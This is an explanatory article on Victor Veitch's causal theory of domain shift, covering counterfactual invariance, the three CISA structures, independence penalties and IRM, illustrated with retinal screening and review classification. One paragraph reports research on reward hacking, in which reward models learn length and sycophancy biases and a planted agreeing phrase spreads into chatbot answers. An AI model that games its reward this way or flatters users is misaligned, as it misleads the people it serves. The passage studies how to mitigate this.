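# Victor Veitch's causal account of domain shift and domain-invariant representation learning

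## Domain shift and counterfactual invariance

Domain shift is a mismatch between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it is later applied to. For example, a model can do well on images from the hospital that supplied its training data but badly on images from a hospital across town. Many methods try to prevent this by learning "invariant" representations, which are internal summaries of the input that stay the same, in some sense, across domains. The methods differ in what they require to stay the same. Since 2021, Victor Veitch, a statistician at the University of Chicago and Google Research, and several co-authors have argued that the right requirement depends on the causal structure of the data, above all on whether the thing to be predicted is a cause or an effect of the input.

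Wang and Veitch, in *A Unified Causal View of Domain Invariant Representation Learning*, use a screening project in Thailand as an example of domain shift. The project screened for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an MIT Technology Review article of April 2020. Google put a deep learning system that reads photographs of the retina into 11 clinics, where Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The system was trained on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI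 systems that put people at the center*, named lighting as one of the conditions that vary among clinics and affect image quality. Wang and Veitch also mention cameras and eye drops, which change the photograph without changing the disease.

The problems in Thailand, though, were mostly rejected images, extra trips for patients and slow internet, rather than wrong diagnoses. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system was 94.7% accurate for vision-threatening disease, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked its readings. The example is therefore good evidence that inputs change in clinics, but weaker evidence that this change makes predictions much less accurate.

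### Risk, confounders and causal graphs

Write X for the features (here the photograph), Y for the label (whether the patient has the disease) and E for the domain, meaning the clinic that an example comes from. Each clinic e has its own probability distribution P_e(X, Y). The risk of a predictor f at clinic e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E_{P_e}[L(Y, f(X))]

where the loss L grows as the prediction gets worse. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the examples from all clinics and picks the f with the lowest average loss. It ignores E.

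ERM will use anything that predicts Y in the pooled data. Suppose that clinics in poor districts have darker examination rooms, and that their patients have more advanced disease because fewer of them get treatment. A dark photograph then predicts disease, and ERM will use darkness as a predictor. At a new clinic where the room is dark only because a lamp is broken, the predictions will be inaccurate.

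A causal graph makes the example precise. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if A directly causes B. Poverty has arrows to both room lighting and disease. Such a common cause is called a confounder, U, and it is unrecorded in the problems considered here. Room lighting is a spurious factor, Z, because it influences the photograph and is statistically associated with the disease but does not cause it. The share of sick patients may also differ between clinics, and this change in P_e(Y) is called prior shift.

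The graph also shows which variables are independent. The notation A ⊥ B | C means that A and B are independent once C is known, which holds if C blocks every path between them. University of Washington's *Structural Relationships and Independence* gives the blocking rules. If the arrows run through a variable in a chain, or both lead out of it, the path is open at that variable unless C includes it. If both arrows point into the variable, it is a collider, and the path is blocked there unless C includes the collider or something it causes.

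Disease and lighting both affect the photograph, which makes it a collider. Even if the two are unrelated across all patients, they become related among photographs with a dark patch, because a broken lamp makes the patch less likely to be a haemorrhage.

### Five kinds of invariance

Wang and Veitch compare five families of methods. Each learns a representation φ(X) and puts a predictor w on top of it, and each asks something different of φ:

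- Data augmentation alters the training images in ways that leave the label alone, such as changing the brightness, and asks that φ(t(X)) = φ(X) for every such alteration t.
- Matching the representation across domains asks for φ(X) ⊥ E. Nobody could then tell from φ(X) which clinic an image came from.
- Matching the representation within each label asks for φ(X) ⊥ E | Y. Sick patients look alike at every clinic, and so do healthy ones.
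- Matching the label given the representation asks for Y ⊥ E | φ(X). A given value of φ(X) then means the same chance of disease everywhere.
- Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) asks for one predictor that is optimal in every training domain: some w that lies in argmin_v E_{P_e}[L(Y, v(φ(X)))] for all e.

An example shows how these conditions conflict. Suppose 10% of patients are sick at clinic A and 50% at clinic B, and φ(X) is a yes/no flag for visible lesions that is positive for 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy at both clinics. Because these rates are the same at both clinics, the flag satisfies φ(X) ⊥ E | Y. But it is positive for 18% of all patients at A (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) and 50% at B, so φ(X) ⊥ E fails. A flagged patient has a 50% chance of being sick at A (0.09 / 0.18) and a 90% chance at B (0.45 / 0.50), so Y ⊥ E | φ(X) also fails, and no single prediction for flagged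 patients is optimal at both clinics, as IRM would require. A method that enforces φ(X) ⊥ E would have to discard or distort the flag, even though eye doctors look for such lesions.

Somebody therefore has to choose, and benchmarks have not settled the matter, since no family beats ERM consistently.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch's way of choosing goes back to a paper about stress tests for text classifiers. A stress test changes something in the input that should not matter and checks whether the prediction moves. For example, one swaps "Mexican" for "Indian" in a sentence about tasty food and looks at the predicted sentiment. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this practice into a definition. Let X(z) be the input that would have arisen if the spurious factor Z had taken the value z and all else had stayed the same.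 A predictor f counts as counterfactually invariant when a change in the spurious factor alone never changes its output:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for all z and z'

leaving aside cases of probability zero. For the retinal model, this means that the same eye must get the same result in a bright room and in a dim one.

A counterfactually invariant predictor f can use only part of the input X. For example, an eye has a full set of possible photographs, one for each level of lighting, and this set is the same whichever lighting was actually used. The invariant part of X, written X_z^⊥, is whatever could be worked out from either the actual photograph alone or the full set alone. Veitch and colleagues proved that if Z, here the lighting, takes discrete values, this part exists, and that f is counterfactually invariant exactly when f(X) depends on X_z^⊥ alone. Nobody has to know what the invariant part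 consists of, which is convenient for text, where listing every relevant topic and tone would be impractical.

Nobody can check the property directly on ordinary data, however. The nurse took each photograph under one level of lighting, and the other photographs do not exist. What one can check are its consequences. If f uses only X_z^⊥, then any independence that the graph implies for X_z^⊥ must also hold for f(X), and one can measure it as long as somebody recorded Z. Theorem 3.2 of the paper gives three cases:

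- If the label causes the features (anti-causal structure), then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.
- If the features cause the label, and Z and Y may share a confounder but did not affect which examples entered the sample, then f(X) ⊥ Z.
- If the features cause the label, and Z and Y have no confounder but may have affected which examples entered the sample, then f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This case also requires a "purely spurious" association: once Z is known, nothing in X beyond the invariant part helps to predict Y.

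The first two cases follow from the blocking rules. In the scans, disease causes lesions, so lighting and lesions are connected through the path Z ← U → Y → X_z^⊥, and conditioning on Y blocks it. In product reviews, readers decide from the text whether a review is helpful, so the text causes the label. The path is then Z ← U → Y ← X_z^⊥. Because Y is a collider, this path is already blocked, and conditioning on Y would open it. The condition that is correct for the scans is therefore generally wrong for the reviews.

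These independences are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient. Suppose dimming the light changed one sick patient's result from positive to negative and another's from negative to positive. The rate of positive results among sick patients would stay the same, so f(X) ⊥ Z | Y could still hold even though the light changed both patients' results. Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a basic limit of observational data.

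They also worked out how counterfactually invariant predictors perform in new domains. They considered domains that share a causal graph and the label frequencies P(Y) and differ only in the confounder or in how examples entered the sample. In an anti-causal problem, P(X_z^⊥ | Y) is then the same in every domain. Since P(Y) is also the same, Bayes's rule gives the same P(Y | X_z^⊥) everywhere, and the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training is also the best one in the new domain. If the features cause the label and there is confounding, the result also requires that the association be purely spurious and that the effects of X_z^⊥ and U on Y be additive. Otherwise the features could relate to the label differently in each domain.

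The guarantee has two limitations. It assumes fixed label frequencies, so it doesn't cover prior shift, which was the difference between clinics A and B above. Also, the best invariant predictor may not be the best predictor. For example, suppose the input is a single feature X that equals 1 only when Y and Z both equal 1. Then X = 1 implies Y = 1 in every domain, but an invariant predictor has to ignore X and give everyone the same answer.

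### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

To push a model towards the right independence, Veitch and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss, multiplied by a weight λ. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they coincide. For Z with two values, the marginal penalty is

MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))

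and it enforces f(X) ⊥ Z. The conditional penalty computes the same distance separately among examples with Y = 0 and with Y = 1 and adds the two, which enforces f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

They tested both penalties on BERT, a language model from Google, starting with Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry. In the first experiment they created the spurious factor Z with a coin flip, which decided which meaningless suffix to add to common words such as "the". They resampled the reviews so that Z agreed with the rating Y only 30% of the time. People write reviews to explain their rating, so this is an anti-causal problem. Because the suffix was artificial, they could swap it to get true counterfactuals. With the conditional penalty, the swap changed the predicted label in 1.4% of reviews. The marginal penalty got this down to 2.8% at best, and doing so greatly reduced accuracy. The conditional penalty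 did better, as predicted, but these are two small numbers from an artificial problem.

A more telling experiment used the reviews' real wording, with Z as the star rating, a proxy for sentiment. The anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, and the causal task was to predict whether readers had found the review helpful. The stress test swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. On both tasks, predictions changed less under these swaps when the model was trained with the penalty that matched the task's causal structure. Enforcing the wrong invariance can do harm, since the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps on the anti-causal task.

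The team used the same reviews to test domain shift. Z and Y agreed 30% of the time in the training data, and the team varied that figure in the test sets. Plain BERT lost accuracy quickly as agreement rose, and on the helpfulness task it did worse than chance at 80% agreement. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

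The last test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Contradictions in MNLI contain negation words like "not" unusually often. Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, which makes the problem anti-causal. The conditional penalty substantially raised accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on plain BERT.

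These results fit the theory, but partly because of how the team constructed the data. They created the confounding on the helpfulness task by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, and they balanced the labels in every review test set so that prior shift could not interfere. They also acknowledge that the penalty discards more information than it should if another common cause links the invariant part of X to Z.

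The idea has since been applied to language models. Developers often tune a chatbot against a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones, and the scores also reflect the raters' biases. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, targeted four biases: length, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), inferring a verdict from the topic, and demographic discrimination. They sorted answers into bins by the spurious factor, such as length, and penalized the MMD between the scores in every pair of bins. Their causal graph justifies only this unconditional penalty, but they also tried a conditional one that treats preferred and rejected answers separately. In one test they planted the phrase "Yes, you are right." in 80% of preferred answers. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers contained the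 phrase on 92.67% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty cut this to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%. On discrimination, where lower scores are better, the average was 0.058 with the unconditional penalty, 0.084 with the conditional one and 0.121 with neither. On film reviews that mention the planted topic, the conditional penalty reduced average accuracy from about 74% to 58%. The penalties can clearly work, but here the better one was found by trial and error rather than from the causal graph. Rather than add a penalty, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train on extra pairs of answers that differ mainly in spurious features and are labeled "tie".

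### The two papers of 2022

The 2021 method works with data from a single domain, but it needs a record of Z or a proxy for it. Clinics rarely record how bright the room was, and often nobody knows which factors matter. The methods in Veitch's two 2022 papers work without observing Z, but they need training data from several domains.

Zihao Wang and Veitch presented the more general of the two papers at an ICML 2022 workshop on spurious correlations, invariance and stability. The August 2022 preprint has the workshop title, *A Unified Causal View of Domain Invariant Representation Learning*, and the February 2023 version is titled *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*. The paper defines a class of domain shifts, CISA, in which only the distribution of the unobserved confounder changes, and works out which of the five invariances suits which causal structure.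 *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (Jiang and Veitch, 2022) considers only problems where the label causes the features. This paper, from the main track of NeurIPS, adds a learning algorithm, ACTIR, that can also adapt quickly to a new domain.

For anti-causal problems, the 2021 theorem gives the condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, and the 2022 results give a similar one, φ(X) ⊥ E | Y. Veitch and colleagues had already called this match essentially a coincidence. Let Z be the score of a review and E the website that published it. There is no need for the prediction to be the same as if the review had appeared on another website. E is useful instead because each website has its own mix of the unobserved causes that tie Z to Y.

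## Three causal structures and the invariance each implies

If domains differ only in their mix of unobserved causes, then the rest of the process that produces the data is the same everywhere. Wang and Veitch turned this idea into a definition. A set of domains is Causally Invariant with Spurious Associations (CISA) if there are an unobserved spurious factor Z and an unobserved confounder U such that, for every domain e,

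P_e(X, Y) = ∫ P_0(X, Y, Z | U) P_e(U) dZ dU

P_0 is the same in every domain. In the retinal example, it is the joint distribution of photographs, diagnoses and lighting levels at a given level of poverty, and P_e(U) is the distribution of poverty levels among clinic e's patients. Integrating over U averages over those poverty levels, and integrating over Z removes the unrecorded lighting.

Z must not cause the disease, Y, because a model that ignored a cause of Y would lose useful information. Z must also be associated with Y, because otherwise a model trained in the ordinary way would be unlikely to use it. U creates this association by causing both Z and Y, but U must not confound the relationship between Y and the invariant part of the features, X_z^⊥.

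Suppose that in better-off districts 10% of patients are sick and every examination room is bright, while in poor districts 50% are sick and only 36% of rooms are bright. Within each type of district, lighting is independent of disease. Two clinics differ only in P_e(U), the mix of districts their patients come from. Clinic A has only patients from better-off districts, and clinic B gets three quarters of its patients from poor ones. The disease rate is 10% at A and 40% at B (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5), and a dark photograph predicts disease in the pooled data.

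Earlier causal work on invariance often let domains differ by interventions on any variable except Y. With so many possible domains, the best invariant predictor uses only the direct causes of Y. Such a predictor can't use a retinal scan to detect disease, since nothing in the scan causes the disease. CISA allows fewer differences between domains, so more features count as invariant.

### Why there are exactly three structures

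Wang and Veitch's Theorem 6 states that a set of domains satisfies CISA if and only if its causal graph belongs to one of three families. The proof goes through the possible arrows between U, Z, Y, X_z^⊥ and X_z, the part of the features that Z does affect. Some arrows are settled from the start. Z causes X_z by definition, and E has a single arrow, to U, because only the distribution of U changes. X_z cannot cause Y, since Z would then cause Y by way of X_z. This leaves the direction of the arrow between X_z^⊥ and Y, and the point where U comes in:

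- If Y causes X_z^⊥, then U must cause Y directly. It can't also cause X_z^⊥, because it would then confound X_z^⊥ and Y. This is the anti-causal structure.
- If X_z^⊥ causes Y and U also causes Y directly, the structure is confounded-outcome.
- If X_z^⊥ causes Y and U causes X_z^⊥, so that U affects Y only through the invariant part, the structure is confounded-descendant.

When X_z^⊥ causes Y, U cannot have arrows to both of them, again because that would be confounding. A few other arrows, such as one from Y to Z, are optional and don't affect the results.

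Retinal screening is anti-causal, because disease damages the blood vessels that the photograph shows. Wang and Veitch's confounded-outcome example is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Z is how upbeat the writer is, and the domains are product types. People who engage with book reviews may be more upbeat than those who engage with electronics reviews, and upbeat people may be more likely to call a review helpful. The link between tone and helpfulness therefore varies with the product.

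The paper's example of the confounded-descendant structure is predicting a disease from a large set of medical tests, such as blood work and body mass, at several hospitals. Some tests reflect causes of the disease and others reflect its effects, and patient demographics (Z) influence the results. Z can't include a cause of the disease, however, which rules out age for many diseases.

Two of the structures extend established kinds of domain shift. Without Z, the anti-causal structure reduces to prior shift, where P(X | Y) stays fixed, and the confounded-descendant structure reduces to covariate shift, where P(Y | X) stays fixed. The confounded-outcome structure reduces to the assumption that P(X) stays fixed.

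### Deriving the three conditions

The ideal representation in a CISA problem is the counterfactually invariant φ that allows the lowest training risk. The requirement of low risk matters because a constant φ, which gives every patient the same value, is also invariant. Nobody can search the invariant functions directly when Z is unobserved. Theorem 10 therefore works like the 2021 theorem, by reading independences of X_z^⊥ from the graph, but with E in place of Z:

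- In an anti-causal problem, E reaches the invariant part along E → U → Y → X_z^⊥. Conditioning on Y blocks this chain, and every other path runs into a collider at Z or X_z. Hence φ(X) ⊥ E | Y.
- In a confounded-outcome problem, the path is E → U → Y ← X_z^⊥. Y is a collider, so the path is blocked as long as one does not condition on Y. Hence φ(X) ⊥ E.
- In a confounded-descendant problem, the path is E → U → X_z^⊥ → Y. Conditioning on X_z^⊥ blocks it. Hence Y ⊥ E | φ(X).

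As stated, the theorem's condition for the confounded-descendant case, Y ⊥ E | φ(X), can fail when φ keeps only some of X_z^⊥. The other two conditions hold for every invariant φ, because if X_z^⊥ is independent of E, with or without conditioning on Y, so is any function of it. Suppose smoking and high blood pressure both cause a disease, and smoking is more common at one hospital. A representation that keeps only blood pressure can be counterfactually invariant, yet patients with the same blood pressure are at higher risk at that hospital. The condition is correct for a φ that keeps all of X_z^⊥, which is usually the one worth finding.

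Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, checked the mismatched pairs of structure and condition and found that X_z^⊥ violates the condition in every one. In the anti-causal graph, the path from E to X_z^⊥ is open unless one conditions on Y, and the path E → U → Y stays open even after conditioning on X_z^⊥. In the confounded-outcome graph, conditioning on Y opens the collider, and U still links E to Y after conditioning on X_z^⊥. In the confounded-descendant graph, E → U → X_z^⊥ is open whether or not one conditions on Y. Their proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables joined by an open path are dependent and their effects don't happen to cancel out.

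### What a mismatched condition does

A sign of disease again appears in 90% of sick eyes and 10% of healthy ones, whatever the clinic or the lighting. At clinic A, as before, 18% of patients have the sign, and half of those are sick. The disease rate at clinic B is now 40%, so 42% of patients there have the sign (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1), and 86% of those are sick (0.36 / 0.42).

Enforcing φ(X) ⊥ E with a penalty would penalize the sign for the gap between 18% and 42%, and enforcing Y ⊥ E | φ(X) would penalize it for the gap between 50% and 86%.

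The model may do something worse than drop the sign, such as flag it only when the photograph is bright. At A every photograph is bright, so it flags 18% of patients. At B it flags 4.5% of all patients from the better-off districts (0.25 × 0.18) and 13.5% from the poor ones (0.75 × 0.36 × 0.5), which again makes 18%. The model now satisfies φ(X) ⊥ E perfectly, but it misses 57% of the patients at B who have the sign, because their rooms were dark. The condition Y ⊥ E | φ(X) has a different problem, because it would hold exactly for a representation that recorded only whether a patient came from a poor district, and the darkness of the photograph is a clue to that. Both would be examples of what Wang and Veitch warn about, that a mismatched condition can increase a model's dependence on the spurious factors.

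The harm here comes from the difference in disease rates. If 10% of patients were sick at both clinics, the sign would appear in 18% of patients at each, and half of those patients would have the disease, so the sign would satisfy all three conditions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes the same point about text. Even if writers express positive and negative feelings in the same words everywhere, the chance that a text containing given words is positive depends on how common positive texts are.

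### Data augmentation

In theory, data augmentation is the only method that works under all three structures. Wang and Veitch treat an alteration of an image as a change in one of its causes. If Z is the angle of the camera, for example, turning the image by 30 degrees gives t(X(z)) = X(z + 30). An alteration t is label-preserving if it always produces an image that some other value of Z would have produced. Brightening a retinal photograph may be label-preserving, but painting out a broken blood vessel is not.

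Theorem 9 assumes a set of label-preserving alterations that covers every possible value of Z. One can train on the original data while requiring φ(t(X)) = φ(X) for every alteration t. Any two versions of the same photograph are linked by some alteration, so φ must give them the same value, which is the definition of counterfactual invariance. The argument doesn't depend on how Y relates to X, so the causal structure doesn't matter.

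The more common practice is to add the altered images to the training data. This effectively sets the lighting at random, regardless of who is sick, and so breaks the link between Z and Y. The theorem then requires the association to be "purely spurious", in the sense of the 2021 paper. A faint haemorrhage visible only in bright light would violate this condition. It isn't part of X_z^⊥, but it still predicts disease in the bright photographs, and a model trained on them would use it.

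The haemorrhage example also shows why a complete set of alterations is hard to get. Software that brightens a dark photograph can't determine whether to add a haemorrhage. A more basic problem is that nobody can list every value of an unidentified factor. Standard alterations can also change the label, as when recoloring a bird turns it into another species, and deep networks sometimes memorize the alterations they were trained on and fail on new ones. An incomplete set can still help. Brightening and darkening retinal photographs should make a model less sensitive to lighting, even if not to the effects of eye drops.

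### Does independence say anything about counterfactuals?

Where augmentation falls short, we have to rely on the three independence conditions, which are weaker than counterfactual invariance. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) derived these conditions from counterfactual invariance without the 2021 paper's assumption that Z is discrete. They also showed that the conditions fall far short of implying counterfactual invariance.

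Their simplest example has a binary Z and a binary outcome, which can stand for a room's lighting (bright or dark) and a model's result (positive or negative). Each patient is one of four types: always positive, always negative, positive only in bright light, or positive only in dark light. Suppose half the results are positive under each lighting condition, so that result and lighting are independent. Half the patients may be always positive and half always negative, in which case the lighting never matters. The same data would also arise if half were positive only in bright light and half only in dark light, in which case the lighting changes every result.

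Fawkes and Evans conclude that no set of independences, by itself, puts any bound on how often a function's output would stay the same if Z changed. By the formula in their own example, the rate of positive results does give a bound. If 10% of results are positive in either light, changing the lighting can change at most 20% of all results. That may be some comfort for a rare disease, though the 20% could include every positive result.

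They also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only counterfactually invariant functions are functions of variables that Z does not affect. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a model with randomly chosen probabilities would have no chance of being one. Intuitively, φ must give the same value to any two inputs that could be the bright and dark versions of the same eye. In a typical discrete model, any two values could be such a pair, so φ must give them all the same value.

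In exceptional cases, Z can change an input and still leave some feature of it invariant. For example, if Z adds exactly 2 to a number, it never changes whether the number is odd or even, though this invariance would disappear if Z sometimes added 1 instead. In images, room lighting affects every pixel, so X_z^⊥ would almost surely be constant, and the ideal representation would give every patient the same prediction.

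Veitch and colleagues had already conceded part of this when they called the independences necessary but not sufficient. Besides the case where changes cancel out across patients, they noted that f(X) can be independent of Z in the data even though Z affects it, for instance if some values of Z never occur in training or if the graph omits a common cause of Z and X. They described the independences as the closest available proxy and pointed to the success of the matching penalty in their experiments.

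That reasonably answers the claim about bounds. A representation that violates the right condition cannot be the ideal one, so the condition still rules out bad candidates, and experiments can show whether the remaining ones are any good. But it doesn't answer the claim that X_z^⊥ may be constant. One can object that real cameras don't behave like randomly chosen discrete models, since a dimmer lamp darkens a photograph in a regular way and doesn't turn any eye into any other. Fawkes and Evans proved their result only for discrete models and left the general case open. Still, exact invariance looks fragile, and a theory of real images would probably need to allow for functions that Z changes only rarely or slightly.

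The gap is also wider when one observes only E. A penalty that compares clinics cannot detect that a representation depends on the camera if the mix of cameras used for sick patients is the same at every training clinic, and likewise for healthy patients. The representation would satisfy the penalty but could still fail at a clinic with different equipment.

### No single constraint fits every shift

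Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reached a conclusion similar to Theorem 10. They sorted recorded attributes of the input, such as color or rotation, by their relationship to the label. An attribute may be independent of the label, be caused by it, share a confounder with it, or be linked to it by how the examples were selected. The features that cause the label satisfy different independences in these cases. They proved that no single independence constraint is valid for all of them, so any method with one fixed constraint will fail on some dataset.

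Their method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), requires the user to specify how each attribute relates to the label, and derives the penalties from that. They tested it on handwritten MNIST digits sorted into two classes. A digit's color was correlated with its class, with a strength that changed between domains, and its rotation varied independently. On the unseen domain, CACM was 54.1% accurate, IRM 39.6% and ERM 25.2%. Guessing would give 50%, and CACM was the only one of 16 methods to beat that, though only slightly. When only color varied, it reached 70.4%, close to the best possible 75%.

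This comparison favors CACM, which uses the recorded color and rotation of the training images, while IRM uses only their domain. In a cleaner test, Kaur and colleagues changed only the constraint. They used photographs of toys from the small NORB collection, with lighting that depended on the type of toy. Making the representation independent of lighting gave 72.7% accuracy, and conditioning on the label raised this to 79.7%. Conditioning on both label and domain, which is correct because the domains contained different toys, gave 85.4%. ERM reached only 65.5%, so even the mismatched constraints helped. But they were riskier, since accuracy fell below 40% as Kaur and colleagues gave an incorrect penalty more weight.

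### Inferring the structure from data

All of this assumes that somebody knows the causal structure. Kaur and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes infer the relationship between attribute and label from data, if all attributes are recorded and those correlated with the label are of the same type. If the features that cause the label also vary with the domain, as with the toys, researchers cannot infer the relationship from the data and have to specify it themselves.

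In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) select training algorithms without identifying a causal structure. They trained a classifier on how algorithms had performed on many datasets with different shifts, then used it to predict which would do well on a new dataset from that dataset's characteristics alone. The classifier picked out good algorithms on synthetic, image and language tasks.

Behnam and Wang try to identify which of the three structures applies. Their method, SaCRL, assumes that a representation can satisfy the correct condition and still predict well, whereas satisfying a wrong one reduces accuracy. It measures how strongly the current representation violates each of the three conditions. The training loss combines the prediction error in the worst domain with a penalty that gives the most weight to the least violated condition, and increasingly so as training goes on. The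 condition with the smallest violation at the end indicates the structure.

On synthetic data with 5,000 examples, SaCRL identified the structure at least 95% of the time. Behnam and Wang also built five tests from published causal networks, and SaCRL was right in 75% to 95% of runs on them. However, none of the five tests was anti-causal, and the method was unreliable with only two training domains.

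On images of colored digits, SaCRL chose the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs, which Behnam and Wang count as correct. But it is unclear what the 92% measures. If the two classes are equally common in every training domain, as in the usual version of this test, a digit's shape satisfies all three conditions, as the sign of disease does at two clinics with equal disease rates. Wang and Veitch note that a simplified version of the problem fits both the anti-causal and the confounded-descendant structure. Accuracy on the new domain was 45.2%, better than ERM's 27.2% but still below chance.

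Behnam and Wang also used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained on three styles at a time. SaCRL selected the anti-causal structure when they left out paintings or sketches, and the confounded-descendant structure when they left out photographs or cartoons. The causal relation between an object and the features of its picture should not depend on which style is left out. Their statistical test rejected all three conditions in every case, so they describe the selected structure only as the closest fit.

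## Invariant Risk Minimization, label reweighting and performance on new domains

The three independence conditions compare whole probability distributions across domains. IRM compares only the best predictor in each domain. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed choosing the representation φ and the predictor w that solve

minimize Σ_e R_e(w ∘ φ) subject to w ∈ argmin_v R_e(v ∘ φ) for every training domain e

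where w ∘ φ means applying φ first and then w. In their first example, a feature X₁ causes Y, and Y causes a second feature X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise, X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ and the noise in Y have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, and the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. The best linear prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself in both domains. From X₂ alone it is 0.952 X₂ in the first domain and 0.976 X₂ in the second. A predictor that uses both features also needs different weights in each domain. IRM therefore keeps only X₁. ERM relies mostly on X₂ and fails wherever something other than Y starts to change X₂.

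IRM is a relaxation of Y ⊥ E | φ(X). If that independence holds, Y has the same distribution given φ(X) in every domain, so the same prediction is best everywhere. This implication is the confounded-descendant half of Wang and Veitch's Theorem 13. The converse can fail. In the example, Y varies more widely around X₁ in the second domain, so Y ⊥ E | X₁ is false, but with squared loss only the mean of Y matters, and the mean is X₁ in both domains. For a binary label, the mean determines the distribution, so the two conditions are equivalent with the usual losses.

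### Prior shift and g-IRM

In an anti-causal problem, IRM usually has no solution. Bayes's rule shows why. For a representation with φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, the odds of disease given φ(X) = h are

P_e(Y=1 | h) / P_e(Y=0 | h) = [P_e(Y=1) / P_e(Y=0)] × [P(h | Y=1) / P(h | Y=0)]

The second factor is the same at every clinic, but the first depends on how common the disease is there. This is why the lesion flag from the first example meant a 50% chance of disease at clinic A and 90% at clinic B. Even a constant φ fails, because the best constant prediction is the disease rate, which differs between clinics.

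Wang and Veitch's generalized version, g-IRM, first reweights each domain to a common label distribution P_0(Y). It asks for a w that lies in

argmin_v E_{P_e}[ (P_0(Y) / P_e(Y)) · L(Y, v(φ(X))) ] for all e

The anti-causal half of Theorem 13 states that every φ with φ(X) ⊥ E | Y satisfies this, whatever P_0 one picks. The proof takes three lines:

E_{P_e}[ (P_0(Y) / P_e(Y)) · L(Y, v(φ(X))) ]
= Σ_y P_e(y) · (P_0(y) / P_e(y)) · E_{P_e}[L(y, v(φ(X))) | Y = y]
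= Σ_y P_0(y) · E[L(y, v(φ(X))) | Y = y]

In the last line P_e(y) has canceled, and the remaining expectation no longer depends on e because φ(X) ⊥ E | Y. Every domain therefore has the same objective and the same best v. In the lesion flag example, after both clinics are reweighted to a 50% disease rate, a flagged patient's probability of disease is 90% at each. The theorem does not cover confounded-outcome data.

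### The two-bit experiments

Wang and Veitch tested this on a toy problem from Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* The label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, each equal +1 or −1. X₁ agrees with Y 75% of the time in every domain (the disagreement rate α is 0.25). X₂ agrees with Y more often than X₁ does in training, but how often varies between domains, and in the test domain it usually disagrees. In the original problem, both labels are equally common, and Kamath and colleagues show that ERM follows X₂ and is wrong 90% of the time in the test domain, while IRM uses only X₁.

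Wang and Veitch made the labels unequal in two ways. Both experiments have four training domains, where X₂ agrees with Y 90%, 80%, 85% and 95% of the time, and a test domain where it agrees 10% of the time.

In the anti-causal experiment they drew Y first, with Y = −1 in 90%, 10%, 70% and 30% of the examples in the four domains, and then made X₁ and X₂ from Y. The test labels were balanced. In the confounded-descendant experiment they drew X₁ first, with those same percentages for X₁ = −1, then made Y from X₁ and X₂ from Y. The trained models gave these outputs, where a positive number predicts Y = +1:

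| X₁, X₂ | Anti-causal: IRM | Anti-causal: g-IRM | Confounded-descendant: IRM | Confounded-descendant: g-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2.53 | 1.16 | 1.1 | 0 |
| +1, −1 | −0.93 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | −0.08 | −1.11 | −1.1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | −3.19 | −1.03 | −1.1 | 0 |

The outputs are log odds, so a 75% chance corresponds to an output of 1.10. In the anti-causal case, g-IRM's output is close to this value regardless of X₂, and its test accuracy is 75%, the best possible. IRM still uses the spurious X₂ because X₁ alone doesn't predict Y consistently across the training domains. When X₁ = +1, the chance that Y = +1 is 25% in the first training domain and 96% in the second.

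Wang and Veitch do not report IRM's test accuracy, but it can be calculated from the signs in the table. IRM predicts +1 only when both features are +1, so it gets 7.5% of the positive test examples right (0.75 × 0.1) and 77.5% of the negative ones (1 − 0.25 × 0.9), which averages to 42.5%. If the output of −0.08 had been slightly above zero, IRM would have predicted from X₂ alone and been right 10% of the time.

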